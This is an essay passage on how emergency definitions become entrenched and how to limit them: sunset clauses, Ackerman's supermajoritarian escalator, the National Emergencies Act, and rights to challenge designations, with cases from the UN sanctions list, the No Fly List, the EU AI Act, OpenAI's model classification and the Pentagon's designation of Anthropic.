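Walker distinguishes three degrees of resistance to change. A program is entrenched if a government could still reverse it with difficulty, embedded if reversal has become extremely hard, and permanent if reversal is impossible, which he thinks is true of very little in social life. He says an entrenched program becomes embedded when the country builds the factories and bases, works the weapons into its military plans, enters an arms race with its rivals, makes the bomb part of its national identity, tells its citizens a story about why they need it, and gains acceptance from other powers as a nuclear state.

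South Africa had made seven warheads before it dismantled its program. Walker says the program was only entrenched rather than embedded, since the country showed none of the six signs. This argument risks being circular, because any country that disarms could be reclassified as never having been embedded. The six signs reduce that risk, since a researcher can look for them before knowing the outcome. North Korea is still a difficult case. Walker says it is the only nuclear-armed state that has not gained international acceptance, yet few people expect it to be the easiest to disarm.

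Sears blames rivalry between great powers for the failure to control nuclear weapons. Walker puts more weight on domestic causes, including jobs, bureaucratic routine and loyalty to colleagues. He points out that most countries live in the same dangerous world without nuclear weapons, though some of them, such as Japan and Germany, rely on an ally's weapons, which weakens this evidence. His account would still explain why better relations between rivals tend to produce smaller arsenals and not disarmament.

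Jacques Hymans, an American political scientist, argues that people in nuclear-armed states came to speak of the bomb as a kind of god, and that they therefore don't weigh its benefits and drawbacks as they ordinarily would. He traces such language in the United States, India, Pakistan and North Korea. *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics* similarly treats the story of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bomb, as a creation myth that is influential well beyond the United States.

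Religious language could result from the attachment rather than cause it, since people tend to speak solemnly about anything that can destroy a city. Hymans's best evidence is his study of three senior officials, one American, one British and one French, who eventually turned against the bomb. If they dropped the language before they changed their minds about the policy, that would support his argument. Their change of mind also shows that individuals, at least, can lose the attachment.

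### Climate engineering and artificial intelligence

Rendall thinks the same pattern is likely with climate engineering. Governments could cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere, but they would have to keep spraying for as long as the greenhouse gases remained. If a war or a pandemic stopped the flights, temperatures could rise sharply within years. Because an interruption might be unlikely in any given year, governments would be tempted to rely on the spraying and keep burning fossil fuels, exchanging a serious problem for a less likely but much worse one.

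Rendall is less sure about AI. Many writers treat superintelligence as a danger that people pass through once, and assume that solving alignment would make them safe. Rendall doubts this, because alignment may be a long, messy effort and a solution might not last. The risk would then build up year after year, as it does with nuclear weapons. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which competing companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

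In Collingridge's terms, climate engineering is still at the early stage, since nobody has tried it on a scale that would cool the planet. AI is further along because companies and armies already depend on it, but people still disagree about whether it threatens humanity.

### The ratchet debate

The best-known argument that emergencies have lasting effects on government is the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government expands in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but never all the way back to where it would otherwise have been. New agencies gain supporters, and people get used to measures they would once have resisted. For example, employers began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do.

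The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected this kind of argument, at least for civil liberties, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). Governments have given up many emergency powers. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, which let the army hold people without trial, did not outlast the Civil War era. The camps that held Japanese Americans had closed by 1946, and in 1988 Congress apologized and paid survivors $20,000 each. In most respects Americans are freer now than they were in 1789, whereas they would have very little freedom left if every emergency since then had taken some away.

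That last point is good, but it doesn't rule out a ratchet. Courts and protest movements could have expanded freedom faster than emergencies reduced it. Higgs was also writing mainly about government control of the economy, so both sides can be right about their own subject.

The laws of the First World War suggest a way to reconcile them. The Sedition Act of 1918 made it a crime to use "disloyal" language about the government, and Congress repealed it within two and a half years of the armistice. The Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act, both passed in 1917, stayed in force. Prosecutors still use the Espionage Act against people who leak secrets. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt cited the Trading with the Enemy Act when he closed every bank in the country, although the United States was at peace and the emergency was a financial panic. Congress approved the closure three days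 later.

Governments seem to drop measures that visibly hurt their own citizens, because those citizens complain. An unused statutory power hurts nobody and attracts no opponents, so it is likely to remain available to the next president who wants to use it.

Ratchets can also keep a danger from growing. Walker uses the word for steps that make rearmament harder, such as dismantling warheads or banning nuclear tests. He warns, however, that these ratchets weaken over time and that governments can remove them.

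### Hansen's four ways out

Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, distinguishes four ways in which an issue can leave emergency politics. She calls them stabilization, replacement, rearticulation and silencing.

In stabilization, enemies remain enemies but stop treating every dispute as a matter of survival. During détente in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties and expanded trade, but neither gave up its missiles or war plans. Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union within two weeks of its invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and he did not have to explain to Americans that it was an enemy.

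In replacement, a new threat takes the place of an old one. In 1947 Britain and France signed a treaty at Dunkirk to defend each other against Germany. Eight years later West Germany joined NATO, their alliance against the Soviet Union. Fear of Germany had weakened but not vanished, and it was part of the reason Margaret Thatcher resisted German reunification in 1989. Replacement keeps defense institutions running, which may be why it is comparatively easy.

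Northern Ireland is an example of rearticulation, which addresses the grievance behind a threat and gives people another way to pursue their goals. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, people there can be British, Irish or both, and a majority can vote to join a united Ireland. Ireland gave up its constitutional claim to the territory. Someone who wants a united Ireland need no longer be seen as a danger to the state, because there is now a lawful way to seek one. Small armed groups still reject the agreement but have had little success in restarting the conflict.

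A threat is silenced when people stop mentioning it or the authorities stop them. After the Second World War, Yugoslavia's communist government honored the dead as victims of fascism and discouraged public talk about which of the country's peoples had killed which. When communist rule weakened in the late 1980s, nationalist politicians and broadcasters revived the memory of the massacres as proof that the neighbors were about to kill again. Silence can also keep people from getting help. In Sierra Leone after the civil war, Megan MacKenzie found that officials treated male ex-fighters as a security problem and women who had fought as less urgent, so the men got most of the money and attention.

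Stabilization leaves the old definition easiest to revive, because the weapons and plans are still in place. Silencing may be more dangerous in the long run. Americans argued openly about the Soviet threat throughout détente, while Yugoslavs had little practice in answering the claims they heard in 1990. Rearticulation is the safest of the four, but it needs an alternative that people can picture. Vaughan argues in *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony* that scholars have hardly tried to describe a world without nuclear weapons. He thinks the 2017 treaty banning them is a useful first step but gives people little idea of what life without them would be like.

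### Revising a machine

A civilizational defense system that runs on software ought to be easier to revise than a ministry, whose officials have careers to protect and colleagues they don't want to let down. The engineers lowered the cutoff for suspicious laboratory orders from 80 to 70 in one afternoon. Although a ministry can't rerun last year under a different policy, the engineers could have tested their change first by running both cutoffs on the previous year's orders and counting the extra shipments the lower one would hold.

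The people around the program come to depend on it. A company has a contract to maintain it, customs offices have reorganized their work to fit it, and insurers may refuse to cover a shipment it hasn't cleared. After ten years, nobody may remember how to inspect orders without it. Old machines can stay in use for a long time under such conditions. The American system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

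Designers also have a security reason to make changes difficult. If one engineer can quickly change the definition of a threat, an intruder who has her password can too. The member governments might therefore require unanimous approval for any change. This would protect the network from tampering, but it would also let a single government keep a mistaken definition in force, just as any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

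A definition is hardest to revise when the program has learned it from its own decisions. Suppose it holds 300 shipments a month and its operators never open them. Every held order goes into the records as suspicious, and the next version is trained on those records to treat veterinary colleges as dangerous. Each repeated mistake adds to the apparent evidence for the definition. A ministry can deceive itself in the same way, but a retired inspector may remember that the colleges were harmless.

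Opening a random 15 of the 300 shipments each month would break the circle with little effort. If inspectors found nothing dangerous in a year's sample of 180, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the held shipments were dangerous. They would then know roughly how often the network was wrong, but somebody would still have to decide whether stopping one weapon was worth holding fifty or more harmless orders.

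## Time limits and repeated votes on emergencies

The national emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in March 1933 to close the banks was still in force forty years later. According to Little, writing for History.com, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found it and three others still in force, one declared by Harry Truman and two by Richard Nixon. Most of the banks had reopened within weeks, but no president had to explain why the emergency continued.

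An emergency with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. How much difference the date makes depends on who can do so and how many people have to agree.

### The supermajoritarian escalator

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed what he called the "supermajoritarian escalator", under which renewing an emergency requires increasingly large majorities in the legislature. He had in mind terrorist attacks like those of September 2001. He explained in The American Prospect that the president could act alone for only a week or two, while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority of both houses could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

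Suppose a country's parliament has a single chamber with 200 members. On 1 March a bomb kills 300 people at a railway station, and the president lets the police hold suspects without charge.

| Date of vote | Votes needed | Votes in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 101 | 170 | Continues to 8 May |
| 8 May | 120 | 150 | Continues to 8 July |
| 8 July | 140 | 138 | Lapses |

More than two-thirds of the members wanted to continue the emergency in July, but 62 withheld their consent, which was enough to end it. The police must now charge the people they are holding or release them.

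The 62 could also have bargained. A president two votes short in June might have offered to limit detention to fourteen days. Ackerman expected presidents to use their powers more gently from the start if they knew they would need the opposition's votes later. He also wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with access to all the government's documents, since otherwise they would have to rely on the government's own account of its success when they voted.

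### Objections to the escalator

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge argued that Ackerman's proposed powers were too broad and did not last long enough. They pointed out that much of the work of preventing terrorism is dull and continuous, such as sorting and sharing information. Mass detention for a few months might reassure the public without making anybody safer.

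They also doubted that legislators could resist calling an attack an emergency. If an attack on a shopping mall killed a dozen people, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it was too small to be an emergency. Repeated votes might not make legislators more careful, because undecided members may go along with the majority.

In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) conceded that his critics were right to be skeptical, but he thought treating terrorism as a war was worse. George W. Bush had presented terrorism as either a crime or a war and had chosen war. A limited emergency would give the next president a third option. Ackerman argued that judges might protect individual detainees but would not stop a president from treating the invasion of another country as one more battle in a war already under way.

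A harder objection is that a minority could end a defense that people still need. Ackerman answered that even an 80% majority would be within reach if terrorists kept striking with devastating effect. French experience suggests he was right. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly voted by 551 to 6 to extend a state of emergency. In July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. That December, the Assembly extended the emergency again by 288 to 32, or 90% of the votes cast.

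The wording of the rule could have changed the result of the same vote. The 288 were only half of the Assembly's 577 members, so the emergency would have lapsed if the threshold had been 80% of all members.

Ackerman's answer works less well for a danger without visible signs. A bomb in July would probably persuade the two missing members in the example, but a laboratory quietly engineering a virus would not.

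### The National Emergencies Act

Congress adopted a much weaker time limit in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act ended the four old emergencies and, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, made new ones lapse after a year by default. But the president can renew an emergency without a vote by publishing a notice. According to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, the law has never defined an emergency, although declaring one can give the president access to about 150 legal powers.

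Congress originally kept a legislative veto, which let a majority in each house end an emergency without the president's signature. It lost this power because of an immigration case. The House of Representatives had voted to overrule a decision that let Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, stay in the United States. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985 to comply, so the president can now veto an attempt to end an emergency, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house.

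This is nearly the reverse of the escalator. Ackerman's rule would eventually let 21 of the 100 senators end an emergency, while the amended act lets 34 keep one going. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

By June 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, and nearly fifty were still in force. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

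These figures make the country sound more exceptional than it is, because most of the emergencies freeze the property of foreign governments, officials and armed groups. Few Americans notice them, and even the officials in charge can lose track of them. One of the Iran emergencies lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Joe Biden signed the resolution a month before he had planned to end the emergency.

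### The 2026 ruling on tariffs

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the country's trade deficits, and used them to impose tariffs. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate foreign transactions during an emergency. ASIL, an association of international lawyers, lists a 10% tariff on imports from all trading partners and rates of up to 145% on some Chinese goods.

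On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law does not let a president impose tariffs, even after declaring an emergency, as Hickey (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. The Court struck down the tariffs, which Roe would call the mobilization, without deciding whether trade deficits were an emergency, which Roe would call the identification.

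The emergency declarations outlasted the tariffs that relied on them. The Brennan Center records that Trump renewed the trade emergency on 24 March, a month after he lost the tariffs he had declared it to support. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, he ended the tariffs on countries that supplied Cuba with oil but kept the Cuba emergency.

The ruling was still a serious limit, since it ended a measure that affected nearly everything the country imported. But a president can use an emergency that remains in force to justify another measure that the law allows. It's also hard to say what would end this emergency. The United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976, so a legislature that had to renew the emergency every two months would be voting on the same facts each time.

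### International health emergencies

The World Health Organization can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" only for an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general asks a committee of outside experts for advice but makes the decision alone.

A declaration lets the director-general issue temporary recommendations, such as on vaccination or screening travelers. They do not bind governments, and they expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, normally after consulting the committee again.

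The mpox emergency of 2022 followed this procedure. Mpox, a relative of smallpox, began spreading in countries where it had been rare. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July, when six members were in favor and nine against. Two days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. The committee met three more times, and he extended the recommendations while cases fell. On 11 May 2023, with new cases down almost 90% from the previous three months, he accepted its advice to end the emergency. By then countries had reported more than 87,000 cases and 140 deaths.

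In August 2024, after a new strain of mpox spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its neighbors, Tedros declared a second mpox emergency, which he ended in September 2025. Ending the first one had not prevented him from acting again. This is a good reason to let emergencies lapse, provided that declaring a new one is quick.

WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014, and its emergency committee was still recommending extensions in 2025, after more than forty meetings. Under the rules, temporary recommendations may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. For polio, that was in May 2015. WHO has continued them since, presumably because the committee finds anew at each meeting that an emergency exists. The committee still reviews the emergency every three months, but polio takes decades to eradicate, so the experts will nearly always reach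 the same conclusion.

Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt society or trade. The disease must also require a faster and fairer international response. The amendments did not change the three-month limit. The United States rejected them.

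### What happens when the deadline comes

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared emergency rules in constitutions around the world. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), they found that basic rights suffer more after natural disasters in countries where an emergency is easier to declare. They also report the link between executive power and disaster deaths that Cremer and Kemp cite.

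The finding on rights supports strict rules, but it doesn't prove that the rules protect anyone, because countries whose politicians already respect rights may be more likely to write strict rules. Unstable democracies also use emergency powers far more than stable ones, according to two political scientists quoted by the Niskanen Center.

Evidence on sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, comes mostly from particular laws, so we can't reliably say how often the clauses lead to revision overall. Routine renewal is common. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. For much of the 1980s and early 1990s Labour, the main opposition party, voted against renewal and lost. After the 1987 election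 Labour held 35% of the seats, so under Ackerman's rule it could have ended the act by itself. The Irish Republican Army was still bombing British cities at the time, so people will disagree about whether ending the act would have been an improvement.

Lawmakers seem more likely to revise an emergency power when new information becomes available before the deadline. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed one of the others, which let the government collect business records, several times. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a vote, but most people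 would not have known what the vote was about without the leak.

Texas tries to produce such information routinely. Most of its state agencies expire every twelve years unless the legislature renews them, and a permanent staff investigates each agency before the legislature decides. Since 1977 the state has abolished about forty agencies and merged about fifty others, though a licensing agency is probably easier to abolish than a power to detain suspects.

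Governments can also keep emergency restrictions past a deadline by moving them into ordinary law. In September 2021 Poland declared an emergency along its border with Belarus, which was sending migrants across. The Polish constitution allows only one extension, of up to sixty days. When the extension ran out, parliament passed a law that let the interior minister keep most outsiders away from the border, and the ban lasted until the following summer. Ackerman had warned in 2004 that Poland's fixed limit encouraged lawlessness, because it ends an emergency whether or not the danger is over, but in this case the restrictions continued legally.

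South Africa's constitution has a short version of the escalator, requiring 60% of the National Assembly to approve later extensions of a state of emergency. During COVID-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it a month at a time without a vote, and it lasted two years.

### Dangers that do not end on a date

Time limits work best for a danger that starts suddenly and ends visibly, such as a riot, a bank panic or a wave of infections. Legislators can tell at each vote whether the danger has eased. If they end the emergency too soon, they will probably find out in time to declare another.

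A slow or permanent danger meets none of these conditions. The risk that somebody will engineer a plague is about the same the day after a failed vote as the day before. Under the escalator, a network that guards against it would need 80% support every two months indefinitely, and sooner or later it would lose a vote for reasons unrelated to the danger. The Dutch would be foolish to make the upkeep of their dikes depend on such votes. Ackerman never proposed the escalator for such cases. He designed it for attacks that kill many people without threatening the survival of a democratic state, and thought that an existential threat might justify much wider powers.

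The people who run a permanent defense can still put time limits on its harsher measures. The virus network could keep its monitoring under ordinary law, with a budget and regular reviews, but orders to close a laboratory could expire after thirty days unless inspectors produced new evidence. When the engineers lowered the cutoff for suspicious shipments from 80 to 70, the change could have expired after six months unless the delegates voted to keep it.

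Software would enforce that deadline more strictly than a government does. American officials seem to have carried on as usual when the Iran emergency lapsed in 2018, but the program would go back to 80 on the deadline even if the delegates had just forgotten to vote. A smuggler who knew the date could wait for it. Holding the vote a month early would make an accidental lapse less likely. Keeping the date secret would make it harder for smugglers to plan around, but would also hide it from honest customers.

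The delegates would vote on totals, such as 300 held shipments a month, and could reasonably decide that 70 was the right cutoff. The veterinary college would still be waiting for its centrifuge and would need a way to argue its own case.

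## Rights to challenge a designation

The veterinary college can't challenge its designation until somebody tells it about it, and so far it knows only that its supplier is late. A letter from the network would help, but "your order indicates weapons work" is too vague to answer. The college needs the reasons, such as that it bought a large centrifuge and a lot of growth medium in the same month. It also needs to see the evidence, in case the inspectors have confused it with a company of a similar name. Its answer should then go to somebody who didn't make the original decision, who has the power to release the centrifuge and must decide by a set date.

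A challenge therefore needs notice, reasons, access to the evidence, an independent reviewer, a remedy and a deadline. If any of these is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, a reviewer who can't release the centrifuge can only give the college an opinion. Without a deadline, an order to release it could take three years, which would be too late to help this year's cattle.

### Yassin Kadi and the UN list

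On 17 October 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Every UN member then had to freeze his assets. Nobody gave him a hearing. At first, only a government could request a listed person's removal. The committee decided by consensus, so any of its fifteen members could keep a name on the list.

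Kadi sued in the European Union's courts because the EU had copied his listing into its own law. He lost in 2005, when judges held that they had almost no power to review a Security Council decision. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed. It reviewed the EU regulation, not the UN list, and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had never given him the evidence or a chance to reply. The court accepted that officials can't warn a suspect before the first freeze, because he would move his money, but held that they must give their reasons at the time or soon afterwards.

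The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, received his reply and listed him again. One of the UN's reasons was that he had held shares in a Bosnian bank where people may have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him a second time, holding that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. Officials may withhold secret evidence from the suspect, but if they also withhold it from the judges, the judges must decide without it. The EU had no evidence to show, because it had relied on the UN committee's summary.

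By then the ruling hardly mattered to Kadi, because the UN committee had removed him from its list in October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him. The removal followed a review by the Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in December 2009 under pressure from cases like his. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments and about two more in dialogue with the listed person, often face to face. The Ombudsperson then advises the committee on whether the listing still has a reasonable and credible basis.

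At first, any one of the committee's fifteen members could still block the removal of a name. The Security Council changed this rule in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it, or one of them refers the case to the Council and the Council votes to keep it. That decision requires nine votes and no veto.

By the mid-2020s the office had handled about a hundred petitions, and roughly two-thirds of the reviews it completed had ended in removal from the list. In the first decade under the new rule, the committee never united to overrule a recommendation to remove someone. People with strong cases are more likely to petition, and some petitioners had left al-Qaeda after the committee listed them, so these figures don't show that two-thirds of the list was wrong.

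The office has serious weaknesses. A government can refuse to show the Ombudsperson its secret evidence. The post stood empty for almost a year from August 2017. The UN hired the Ombudspersons on consultants' contracts, and one of them, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021, complaining that the office lacked independence. People on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use the office.

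### The No Fly List

The No Fly List is the part of the American terrorist watchlist that keeps people off planes. For years, travelers who asked why they couldn't board received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed. Thirteen American citizens and residents sued in 2010, including Ayman Latif, a disabled Marine Corps veteran who had been stranded in Egypt. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the procedure violated their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away a right. A few months later, four years after they sued, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

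Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has turned away can find out whether they are on the No Fly List and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review. But the government can withhold any reason it considers too sensitive, and an appeals court accepted this in 2019. Other foreigners can't use this procedure, and neither can people who are only on the wider watchlist.

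Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents in Sudan told him in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List and offered to take him off it if he became an informant at his mosque in Oregon. He refused and sued in 2013. The government removed him in 2016 without explanation and asked the courts to drop the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let it continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct. The justices didn't decide whether the listing had been lawful, but their ruling makes it harder for officials to avoid defending their reasons in court by removing each person who sues and keeping everyone else on the list.

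### How the European Union designates AI models

A designation can also apply to a product. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These companies must test their models for such dangers, reduce any they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

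Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate this figure as

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations and falls just short. With 17 trillion tokens it takes about 1.02 × 10^25 and crosses the line. A company can do this calculation before it starts training, and so can any outsider who knows the two numbers, much as anyone can check an asteroid against its warning threshold.

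Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A company whose model is designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The Commission can amend the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

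These rights formally cover most of what a challenge needs, and the company can also take the Commission to the EU's courts. The main weakness is that the Commission applies the threshold, can change it, and hears the first challenge to it. The rights also belong almost entirely to companies. A hospital worried about an unlisted model, for example, has no comparable right to demand that the Commission add it to the list.

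### OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classifies its own models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules on dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model was "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal group advised on the classification, and the company's leaders decided.

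On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

OpenAI deserves some credit for a classification that limited what it could sell, and for reaching it in less than four weeks, which few regulators could match. But it also wrote the threshold, measured its own model against it and chose the consequences. Outsiders could test Astra, as the British government's AI Security Institute did, but they couldn't change the classification. Someone who thinks a Critical model should never have gone on sale has nowhere to appeal, and the same is true of a hospital security team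 that wants the restricted tools to defend its network. Hugging Face was in that position after the July attack and turned to a Chinese model.

OpenAI can also rewrite the threshold. The 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. In Europe, the company's judgment isn't final, because Astra almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train, so OpenAI has to deal with the Commission whatever its own framework requires.

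### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic let the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for anything except lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave the company three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to serve. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding, "This decision is final." The four-page memorandum explaining the decision was dated 2 March.

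Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. According to its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026), it did not receive the underlying determination until 19 March, more than two weeks after the determination took effect. Hegseth had used two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. Anthropic sued over one in California. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows a challenge only in the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice.

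In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She wrote that officials who label an organization a national security risk must first notify it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing, unless there is real urgency. Earlier in August, the appeals court in Washington had applied the same rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

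This case shows why the rule is useful. The main risk cited in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped making the claim. A single exchange of letters in February could have settled the question. Lin's order left the department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

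The appeals court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

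The law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" might do, while the 2018 law covers the risk that any person might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains restrictions into a new version. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She thought the law was about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

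An army has good reason to buy from another company when a product's maker decides what the product will refuse to do, but the majority's definition of a supply chain risk reaches much further. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics contractor would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. On scope, the majority answered that contractors use Claude too, and that Hegseth could choose a clean break instead of examining every use.

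The D.C. Circuit's treatment of the late notice is the most worrying part of its decision for anyone designing a right to challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, explains that Anthropic answered the department's evidence after the designation and that Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would not have changed his mind, so the delay had done no harm. That may be true of Hegseth, but an official who has publicly called a decision final has more to lose by changing his mind than he did before he made the decision. If courts treat a later refusal as proof that an earlier hearing would have been pointless, officials have little reason to hold a hearing before they designate.

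Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force. It bars Claude from Defense Department work but not from other government work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once because it has billions of dollars in revenue, but a company with twenty employees might have closed before the first hearing.

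### A design for the virus network

The network that is holding the college's centrifuge could do better if its members built the right to challenge into the treaty. They could divide the work among four bodies:

- The delegates define the threat. They publish the criteria for holding a shipment, and each criterion expires after two years unless they adopt it again.
- The inspectors apply the criteria. They may hold a shipment for 30 days, but they may not destroy it.
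- A review panel of judges and biologists hears challenges. Its members serve one long term and can't be reappointed, so they have no reason to please anyone. They can see everything the inspectors see.
- A challenger's office, with a fixed share of the network's budget, represents anyone who can't afford a lawyer. It can also challenge a criterion directly, without waiting for a customer to complain.

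Now suppose that the program gives the college's order a score of 74, above the cutoff of 70.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspectors hold the centrifuge and send the college their reasons: its size, a large order of growth medium and no license on file. |
| 3 | The challenger's office assigns the college a lawyer and a biologist. |
| 7 | The college replies that it makes cattle vaccine and that its license is under its former name. |
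| 10 | The inspectors accept the license but still object, because the same equipment could grow anthrax. |
| 14 | The panel hears both sides. In a closed session, the inspectors reveal a tip that somebody at a veterinary college tried to buy a dangerous strain. |
| 18 | The panel finds that the tip concerns another city. It releases the centrifuge on condition that inspectors may visit twice in the next year. |

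The inspectors' concern was reasonable because the equipment could grow anthrax. The panel had to judge whether that possibility justified keeping the centrifuge, and it found a condition that addressed most of the danger. If the college had been unable to explain a second centrifuge, the panel could have extended the hold. The college could then have applied again after six months with new evidence, as a company can under the AI Act.

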